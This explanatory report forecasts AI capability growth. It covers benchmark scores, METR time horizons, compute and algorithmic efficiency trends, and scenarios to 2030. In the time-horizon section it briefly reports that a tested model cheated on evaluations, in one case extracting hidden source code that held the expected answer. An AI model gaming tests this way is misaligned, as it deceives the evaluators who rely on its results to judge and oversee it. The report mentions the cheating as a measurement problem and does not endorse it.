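# Will AI Keep Improving at Its Recent Rate? Forecasting the Next Five Years from the Last Five

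## How AI capability is measured and extrapolated

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved a great deal between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 the best-known language model, a program that learns from text to produce more text, was OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In September 2026 the same company's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that experts had designed to remain too hard for AI. Many forecasts assume that AI will improve as much again by 2031. Is that a reasonable expectation?

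People who expect AI to keep improving at its recent rate take a quantity that has been measured for some years and extend its past growth. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, recommends this as the baseline. It advises forecasters to look at how fast something has grown, find out why, and assume that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Gains in capability are hard to compare, however, because capability has no natural unit. Forecasters mostly extend a model's score on a single test, an index that combines many tests, or the length of task that a model can complete, and an equal gain looks quite different on each.

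### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Suppose a model can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. The model will handle four-hour tasks after one year, 16-hour tasks after two years, and 1,024-hour tasks after five. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of six months. The doubling time stays constant, but the yearly gain rises from three hours in the first year to 768 in the fifth. A quantity that starts at L and doubles every d months equals L × 2^(t/d) after t months.

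On an ordinary chart, such a curve lies almost flat and then shoots upward. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced and the curve becomes a straight line. Forecasters like this scale because they can draw a straight line through the points. But a gain of the same size on this scale means multiplying by the same factor, which is a much stronger claim than adding the same amount.

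Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences over five years. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the starting value by about 380, and one of four months multiplies it by about 32,800. Epoch AI gives the standard explanation that growth is exponential when it is proportional to the current amount, as when investment earns the money for more investment.

### Scores on single benchmarks

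A benchmark is a fixed set of problems whose answers a person or a program can check, and a model's score is the share it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer but other people cannot, even with half an hour to search Google. Each point on a benchmark chart is one model's score on one such test.

Test scores measured as percentages follow an S-curve as models improve, because they can't grow exponentially for long before nearing 100% and because the problems in a test differ in difficulty. A weak model solves only the few easiest problems. Most problems are of medium difficulty, so when a model reaches that level, a modest improvement lets it solve many more. After that, only the hardest problems and a few with wrong official answers remain, so the score rises more slowly. The usual formula for this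 is the logistic curve, score = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. Each equal increase in x multiplies the odds (the share right divided by the share wrong) by the same factor.

If the odds of a right answer on a test double every six months, starting from a score of 2%, the successive scores are roughly 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91 and 95%. Progress would look slow to someone who saw only the first three scores and stalled to someone who saw only the last three, even though the odds doubled at the same rate throughout.

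Measured by odds, a move from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The first multiplies the odds by 2.04 and the second by 2.25. A move from 10% to 12% adds the same two percentage points as the first but multiplies the odds by only 1.23. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts his neglect of this point among the reasons his own early forecasts were too low (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). However, doubling the score roughly doubles the odds only when the score is low. A rise from 48% to 96% multiplies them by 26.

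To forecast benchmark scores, Epoch AI takes the scores that were the best at the time, rescales them so that random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and fits an S-curve to them over time. The fit uses no other inputs, such as computing power or data. The method has worked fairly well as a baseline once scores have reached the middle of the range. But there is no curve to fit where models still score near zero, and benchmarks don't cover some of the work people do. Epoch AI therefore declines to use the method to forecast when general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human.

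### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark tracks progress for only a few years, from the first respectable scores until scores stop improving. With the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI tries to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. The index gives each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's predicted score on a benchmark again follows the logistic curve, with x = steepness × (ability − difficulty). A computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores together. An old model and a new one can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as models in between took both the easy tests and the hard ones.

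The index's scale is arbitrary, as with an IQ score. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Only the differences between models' scores are therefore meaningful. The index also doesn't measure anything its benchmarks leave out.

### The time horizon

The third measure, the time horizon, has an easily understood unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear.

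METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for some tasks METR uses experts' estimates instead. The AI model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, using a "scaffold", which is software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the probability of success on one axis and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the logarithm of the human time on the other. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined in the same way, and is always shorter because the curve falls as tasks get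 longer.

METR addresses several ways people misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire, who need longer than somebody who already knows the code.

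METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because fitting an S-curve to only its early part can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

How well the horizon predicts performance on ordinary work is disputed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By then the best models had passed 16 hours at 50% success on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes inside Google. A horizon of several hours on METR's tasks therefore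 does not mean that models can reliably do several hours of office work. The horizon on real work may still grow at the same rate as on METR's tasks, but the evidence conflicts. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, while Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart implies.

### From 2021 to 2026 on each measure

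No prominent benchmark usefully measures progress over the whole five years. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Todd updated in October 2026, reports that GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond in 2023, and that OpenAI's o1 reached 70% by late 2024, about level with human specialists. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, o1 solved almost nothing. According to Todd, the best model scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which leaves the test with little more to measure. New tests then replace the old ones, and models start with low scores. Kan, Megalaa and Patel launched one in November 2026 that covers chip design, law, biology and eight other fields, and the best model scored 12% on it (*GDPx*).

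The ECI rises more evenly. Its two anchor models were released fourteen months apart and differ by 20 points, and scores have kept rising since. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Twenty points would then correspond to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in task length. The rule only converts one benchmark measure into another, so it cannot settle the dispute about performance on real work.

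The time horizon best shows progress over the whole period. GPT-2 (2019) could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, and GPT-4 (2023) could do tasks that take a few minutes, so the best models of 2021 were somewhere in between. By September 2026, the best models had passed 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, 80,000 Hours puts their time horizon at about three hours, and Naam reads about four hours off the same chart for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

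When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was then using. If a model solves nearly every task in a suite, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops. A month later, METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

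METR has since rebuilt the test. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities stayed on the exponential trend. Models did worse on work that requires judgment, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The warning about 16 hours therefore applies to the older set of tasks. Todd has also estimated horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models from an internal Anthropic index, but this estimate infers results on one scale from another and can't replace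 timing people on tasks of that length.

If the 2021 horizon is set at ten seconds, purely for illustration, then sixteen hours is 5,760 times as long, or between twelve and thirteen doublings. Adding the same amount again would bring the horizon to 32 hours by 2031. Multiplying by the same factor again would bring it to about 92,000 hours, or some 46 years of one person's working time.

Few people, even among those who work with the measure, would defend that last number. The essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's trend to one work-month (167 hours), which it reaches at the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or at the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. The essay advises against extrapolating much further because beyond that point AI may speed up its own development, or limits on computing power may slow it, and because METR has no sharp definition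 of very long horizons.

### The inputs behind the trend

All these measures describe the results of AI development. The main input is computing power, or "compute". Most large models acquire their abilities in two stages of training.

In pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, predicts missing pieces of text. After each prediction, the training program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. Repeating this over trillions of pieces of text produces a model with broad knowledge.

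In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts a problem and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good result. Since 2024, developers have used it heavily to teach models to reason step by step, mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Most benchmarks, and METR's older suite, also consist of tasks that a program can check, so they mainly measure the kind of work that this training improves most directly.

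Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Research compute includes both training compute and the compute a developer uses for experiments. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. It also affects capability, because a model that reasons for longer about a problem often does better. When OpenAI had o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than usual, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising.

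Algorithmic efficiency measures how far improved methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has recently grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. Over five years, that rate would compound to a factor of about 250,000, close to the 300,000 that 80,000 Hours gives for the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

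## Why another five years at the same rate needs more investment or new methods

Effective compute has had to grow this fast because capability rises roughly in line with its logarithm. Each tenfold increase in effective compute improves models by about the same amount, whether they start small or very large, so each further step takes ten times as much as the one before. A steady rise in capability therefore needs inputs that multiply every year. People who expect progress to hold, slow, stall or speed up mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how long the inputs can keep multiplying and what could replace them.

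### Capability and the logarithm of compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to score 179 models, without any information about dates or computing power. They then compared the scores with training compute and fitted this equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues isolated k by comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because those models share a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168.

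Their units can be converted into ECI points. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the same models score 1.81 and 2.65 in those units. One unit is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in training compute with unchanged methods adds about nine ECI points.

The equation has no term for time. Capability has risen each year because developers used more compute (a larger F) and found better methods and data (a larger b). If they did neither, it would stop rising. According to Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have delivered about 0.3 of that with training compute held fixed. The equation gives the remaining 0.25 when compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. On a chart of time horizons, the same steady gain appears as doubling at regular intervals.

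80,000 Hours points out that the "scaling laws" of AI are regularities in the data, not laws of nature, though they have held over wide ranges. For example, as OpenAI increased the compute used to train a coding model by a factor of 100,000, the model solved progressively harder problems. The exact value of k is much less certain than the general shape of the relationship. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of four models each, and the third family gave a much lower k than the other two, for reasons they could not identify.

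### Where the growth in compute came from

80,000 Hours divides the recent growth in training compute into three factors. Each year, developers spent about 2.5 times more, chips became about 1.3 times more powerful, and engineers adapted the chips better to AI work, for another 1.3x gain. Together, these multiplied training compute by about 4.2 a year.

Those rates were current in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives higher ones. Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before. Together, the growth in cost and in performance per dollar multiply to 5.2x a year, which roughly accounts for the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher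 spending makes up about 64% of that growth at the older rates and about three quarters at the newer ones.

Epoch AI also divides the growth in training compute into more chips working in parallel, better chips, and longer training runs. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, which contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. But developers have economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and on current trends the leading ones will reach that limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same pace after that, they would have to add chips faster than they do now.

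The total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs is growing 5x. A few developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that this could end within a few years, after which the top developers' growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world produces.

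### Five more years with and without more spending

Growth of 2.5x a year compounds to about 98x over five years, and 3.5x a year to about 525x. The table extends both sets of rates for five years, then shows what happens if spending stops growing but chips keep improving.

| | Rates of early 2025 (80,000 Hours) | Rates of November 2026 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training, growth per year | 2.5x | 3.5x |
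| Training compute, growth per year | 4.2x | 5x |
| Spending after five years | 98x | 525x |
| Training compute after five years | about 1,350x | about 3,100x |
| Training compute after five years with flat spending | 14x | 7x |

If a training run costs $1 billion today, a run that keeps up with the trend five years from now would cost $98 billion at the older growth rate or $525 billion at the newer one.

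Such sums seem plausible as an extension of the trend, given estimates of what training runs cost. 80,000 Hours estimates that the final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million. A run with 1,000 times as much compute, which it considers possible by around 2028, would cost about $6 billion, plus about $60 billion for the cluster of chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has projected about $10 billion for a run of that size. If the cost grew 2.5x a year from $6 billion in 2028, it would reach about $94 billion in 2031.

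Suppose the developer keeps the budget at $1 billion. At the older rates, better chips would still provide 14 times as much compute after five years, but continuing the trend would take 1,350 times as much, a 98-fold shortfall. To make up for it, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 7.5x a year instead of 3x, or about 24,000-fold over five years instead of 243-fold. At the newer rates, it would have to grow about 10x a year.

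A new method could close part of the gap in one step. The first reasoning models, for example, improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, according to an estimate cited in Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Closing a 98-fold gap within five years would take two more methods with gains that large, in addition to the usual threefold yearly gain, and they would have to work on more than science and mathematics problems.

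Progress would still continue if spending stayed flat, but more slowly. Effective compute would grow about 5x a year (1.7x from chips and 3x from algorithmic efficiency) instead of almost 13x. Because capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, it would improve at about 64% of the recent rate, and five years' worth of progress would take nearly eight. This estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency would keep tripling every year regardless of spending, which there are good reasons to doubt.

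### Why better methods also need growing inputs

Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work. 80,000 Hours argues that a constant rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a research workforce that grows exponentially. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate, it would have more than 50,000 five years later. Many of those employees sell or maintain products, so the number who advance capabilities is uncertain, but it can't double every one to three years for long without exhausting the supply of talent. 80,000 Hours expects the growth to last until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

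Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review and small-scale tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can mislead in both directions. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Epoch AI's review reports. Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, and anyone who tried it might have dropped an idea that works on larger models. Freezing all spending would therefore limit a developer's ability to test new methods as well as the size of its training runs.

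The most serious doubt is that some of the measured gains in efficiency may come from growing compute. Most estimates assume that an improved method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small versions of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. They extended both trends to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimated that the early transformer would be 352 times more efficient than the LSTM at that scale.

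A second change, which also mattered more at larger scale, was in how developers split extra compute between adding parameters to a model and training it on more text. An influential 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of it to add parameters. In 2022, researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. This correction gave another 3.7x gain at 2023 scale.

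Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360x up to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as new optimisers and activation functions, each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. On small models, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

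On this account, a developer with a small, fixed budget would have missed most of the progress in algorithms, and a rising efficiency figure doesn't prove that anyone has recently discovered a better method. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each word. As developers train ever larger models of this kind, the models' efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer. The same models therefore show exponential progress or none, depending on the baseline.

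This weakens the estimate for flat spending. If efficiency gains depended entirely on compute growth, they would shrink with it, and progress would fall to about 36% of its recent rate instead of 64%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the evidence for scale dependence has large gaps. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 relies on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude, so small changes in the slopes would change it substantially. Epoch AI's review, which describes an earlier version of the work, cites a total of more than 20,000x at a somewhat larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and everything else after 2023, and they ran no experiments on training data.

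Most of the recent gains in training efficiency may have come from better data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of representative public model recipes and text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data gains came from filtering the same web pages more carefully. They note that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, and that it is unclear how well text written by AI models can extend it. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

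According to Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data would also explain this improvement, which scale dependence does not explain. If most of it came from better data and better reinforcement learning tasks, progress depends less on the size of training runs than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Progress still depends on money, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

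### How fast algorithmic efficiency has risen

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2x a year to 60x. The familiar figure of 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho. It found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares that figure with two others, Amodei's guess of about 4x and a calculation of about 3x from the falling prices of AI models.

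This agreement offers only limited reassurance. The 2024 paper treats the transformer as a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of that progress to the transformer because they let the gain grow with scale. The 2024 paper also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho, who co-wrote it, calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's review. He accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate, or substantially faster. With updated data, the 95% interval around the 3x estimate runs from 1.5x to 64x.

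The newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, about 6x a year, follows from the equation above. To match the yearly gain from better methods (0.297 units) with compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate is very sensitive to k (0.168 here) because k is in the exponent. It is 4x a year using the Llama 2 models (k = 0.20) and 20x using the Llama 3.1 models (k = 0.12). With all the uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x.

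The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It finds that the least compute used to reach a given level of capability fell 16x to 60x a year among models released between 2023 and 2025. This measures something different from the 3x figure, and it includes gains from training after pretraining, which the 3x figure leaves out. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader found a fall of 16x to 26x a year plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought it overstated algorithmic progress.

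Estimates of efficiency gains can be too high, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. The estimates usually include only the compute used to train the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or more than 200-million-fold per year.

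The catch-up rate is mostly the wrong number for forecasting the best models, because it measures how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. As Epoch AI's review notes, distillation does not let a developer reach a higher capability than before with the same compute, because a stronger model has to exist first. So even if the catch-up rate really is 60x a year, it would not close the 98-fold gap for a developer trying to build the world's most capable model.

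At the other extreme, Patel and Han measured a gain of only 1.57x a year from better recipes and data combined. They used models too small to benefit from scale-dependent improvements, tested them on fairly easy questions, and left out reinforcement learning. Their result is best read as an estimate of how much public improvements to pretraining help on a very small budget.

In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year when all kinds of training are counted, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. Faster efficiency growth makes progress less dependent on spending. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their early 2025 rates, capability would rise at 64% of its recent rate with efficiency growing 3x a year, 72% with 6x, and 76% with 10x. To keep the full recent rate, the yearly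 efficiency multiplier would have to be 2.5 times as large, rising from 6x to 15x or from 10x to 25x, to replace the 2.5x yearly growth in spending. All three percentages are too high if much of the efficiency gain comes from scale or paid-for data.

### Four possible outcomes and the official scenarios

Capability can keep rising at its recent rate if spending keeps multiplying and methods keep improving as before, or if spending slows but new methods make up the difference. If the inputs grow more slowly and nothing replaces them, progress slows. It could stall if current methods cannot handle the remaining tasks at any affordable scale. It could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research, since developers would no longer need to keep hiring more people to sustain the flow of discoveries.

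Official forecasts cover the same range. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes four scenarios: "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". It separately discusses the uncertainty about future inputs. The OECD regards all four scenarios as plausible and says the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science on AI risks.

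The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued at the same rate or taken off by 2030. It has no separate trajectory for a stall. Even in the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks.

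## The view that recent progress will continue to about 2030

The most detailed cases for steady progress are Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* and Benjamin Todd's 80,000 Hours article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Will we have AGI by 2030?* Both examine whether developers can keep adding compute, and then what the resulting models could do. Google DeepMind, which builds some of the leading models, commissioned Epoch AI's report, though Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own.

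Epoch AI treats compute as the input that determines how fast AI improves. It thinks better methods matter too, but mainly because they let developers use more compute. Its forecast therefore depends on whether compute will keep growing and whether extra compute will keep improving models. Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, covers six things that might prevent one or the other.

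### Six reasons why scaling might stop

In 2025, Epoch AI found little public evidence that scaling would "hit a wall", where larger models are hardly better than smaller ones. GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on the same tests, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. Epoch AI does accept that each further increase in scale is harder to pay for, power and supply with data.

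Developers could also run out of public human-written text before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027, because the datasets used to train language models have grown 2.7x a year. Epoch AI expects images, video and audio to fill part of the gap, and AI-generated text to fill much of the rest. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek needed an estimated tens of millions of tokens (words or parts of words) of human-written problems with checkable answers, and the model generated trillions more tokens while working on them. How widely AI-generated data helps is uncertain, because a model's output mostly reflects what the model has already learned.

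Electricity is another possible limit. The largest training runs of 2025 each drew more than 100 megawatts, and their power demand was doubling every year. At that pace, the largest runs would each need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any single power plant produces. Epoch AI thinks electricity is unlikely to limit training before 2028. It suggests that after that, developers could generate power off the grid, using gas or solar farms with batteries, and spread one training run over several data centres.

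Investors might decide that all this costs too much, but Epoch AI argues that the revenue of AI developers was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and match the cost of the hardware. People can do about 34% of work tasks in the United States remotely, and Epoch AI estimates that GDP would rise by 6–10% if AI doubled output on half of those tasks. The gain is much smaller than a doubling because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up would limit total output.

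Epoch AI doubts that a turn to more efficient algorithms would slow the growth of compute, because efficiency has improved all along as compute grew. A method that gets more out of each chip also makes chips more worth buying. Even the transformer did not change the trend in compute growth.

The last worry is that developers will move their compute from training to inference. Epoch AI responds that more training can reduce the compute needed for inference. For example, a model trained with ten times as much compute might need only a tenth of the inference compute for the same work. A developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then get the same output from 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. As long as such trades are available, developers benefit from expanding training and inference together.

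Epoch AI finds none of the six objections compelling and concludes that extending the trend to 2030 is a strong baseline. However, one serious obstacle is enough to slow the growth of compute. If developers had a 90% chance of overcoming each of six unrelated obstacles, they would overcome all six only 53% of the time. Epoch AI's answer to the objection about money is also partly circular. Investors will pay for larger models if revenue keeps growing, revenue will grow if models keep improving, and models will improve if investors pay for larger ones. All three have risen together for years, but a single disappointing generation of models could send revenue and investment into decline. Epoch AI itself calls investment a key uncertainty.

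### What the baseline implies for 2030

If the trend holds, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The biggest cluster of 2020, which could do about 10^18 calculations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years to finish it. Epoch AI expects a cluster large enough for such a run to cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. The developer would use the hardware for years, so a single model's share of the cost would be in the billions.

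Even at Epoch AI, not everyone expected compute to keep growing 5x a year. In a podcast recorded in 2025, its director, Sevilla, and its head of data, Edelman, discussed a slowdown to between 2.5x and 3x once training runs stop getting longer. They still expected 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. A thousandfold increase takes a little over four years at 5x a year but more than six at 3x, so the slowdown is consistent with their forecast only if it comes late or developers devote a larger share of their clusters to one run. Edelman thought developers could increase that share for a couple of years but probably wouldn't.

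To forecast what AI will do with this compute, Epoch AI extends the S-curves it fits to benchmark scores. It then uses the opinions of experts in the field and evidence on how people already work with AI to assess what solving each benchmark would mean in practice. Compute isn't an input to the curves, so the projected 10^29 FLOP serves only to support the assumption that the next five years will resemble the last few.

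In software, Epoch AI projected that models would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027. SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming problems, and RE-Bench of research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours. Nearly all the SWE-bench problems require changes to only one or two files, and each comes with a test that shows whether the fix works. Epoch AI therefore limits its 2030 forecast to well-defined work. It expects AI to fix bugs, add features and write complex scientific software from a plain-language description. Arguably no benchmark covers more open-ended work, such as designing a new database from loose requirements, so Epoch AI has no trend to extrapolate for such work.

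Epoch AI expected the FrontierMath problems to remain difficult for AI until at least 2027, but they did not last that long. Mathematicians thought that an AI able to solve them could check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work while people chose the direction of research. Many also wanted help with formalisation, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can verify it. Epoch AI considered it merely plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030.

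The biology forecast is the clearest example of how AI's capabilities can improve long before their effects appear. Models were on course to solve a test of how small molecules attach to proteins within a few years, and to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030. Predicting how any two proteins interact would probably take longer. But a new drug spends about eight years in trials and approval, so most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were already in trials by 2025, and better AI can do little for them.

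### Todd's four drivers of progress

In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd names four techniques that turn compute into capability and argues that developers can push each of them further until at least 2028.

One source of progress is pretraining. On current trends, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by about 2028, repeating the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Todd concedes that pretraining has grown more slowly recently, because developers found reinforcement learning a better use of their compute. But he takes Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that pretraining still works, because the model was well ahead of trend on a combination of benchmarks and the leading explanation is a larger pretraining run.

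Reinforcement learning had the most room to grow in 2024, when it took up a tiny fraction of training compute. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing power for it when training R1. Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, since a model's correct solutions can train the next model, which then solves harder problems. But it now takes up most training compute, so it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Todd is also unsure how well it will work on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as business strategy. There is some evidence that its gains spread to other areas, since o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it.

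Models can also reason for longer. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about one minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens while solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Developers can make some of the gain from longer reasoning permanent by training a new model on the answers the old one reached slowly. The new model gives similar answers at once and can start thinking from there.

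The fourth driver is better scaffolding for agents, which carry out many steps in pursuit of a goal. A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, but at 99% per step it succeeds in 82%. An agent can therefore seem useless for years and then suddenly become useful, even though the underlying model improved steadily.

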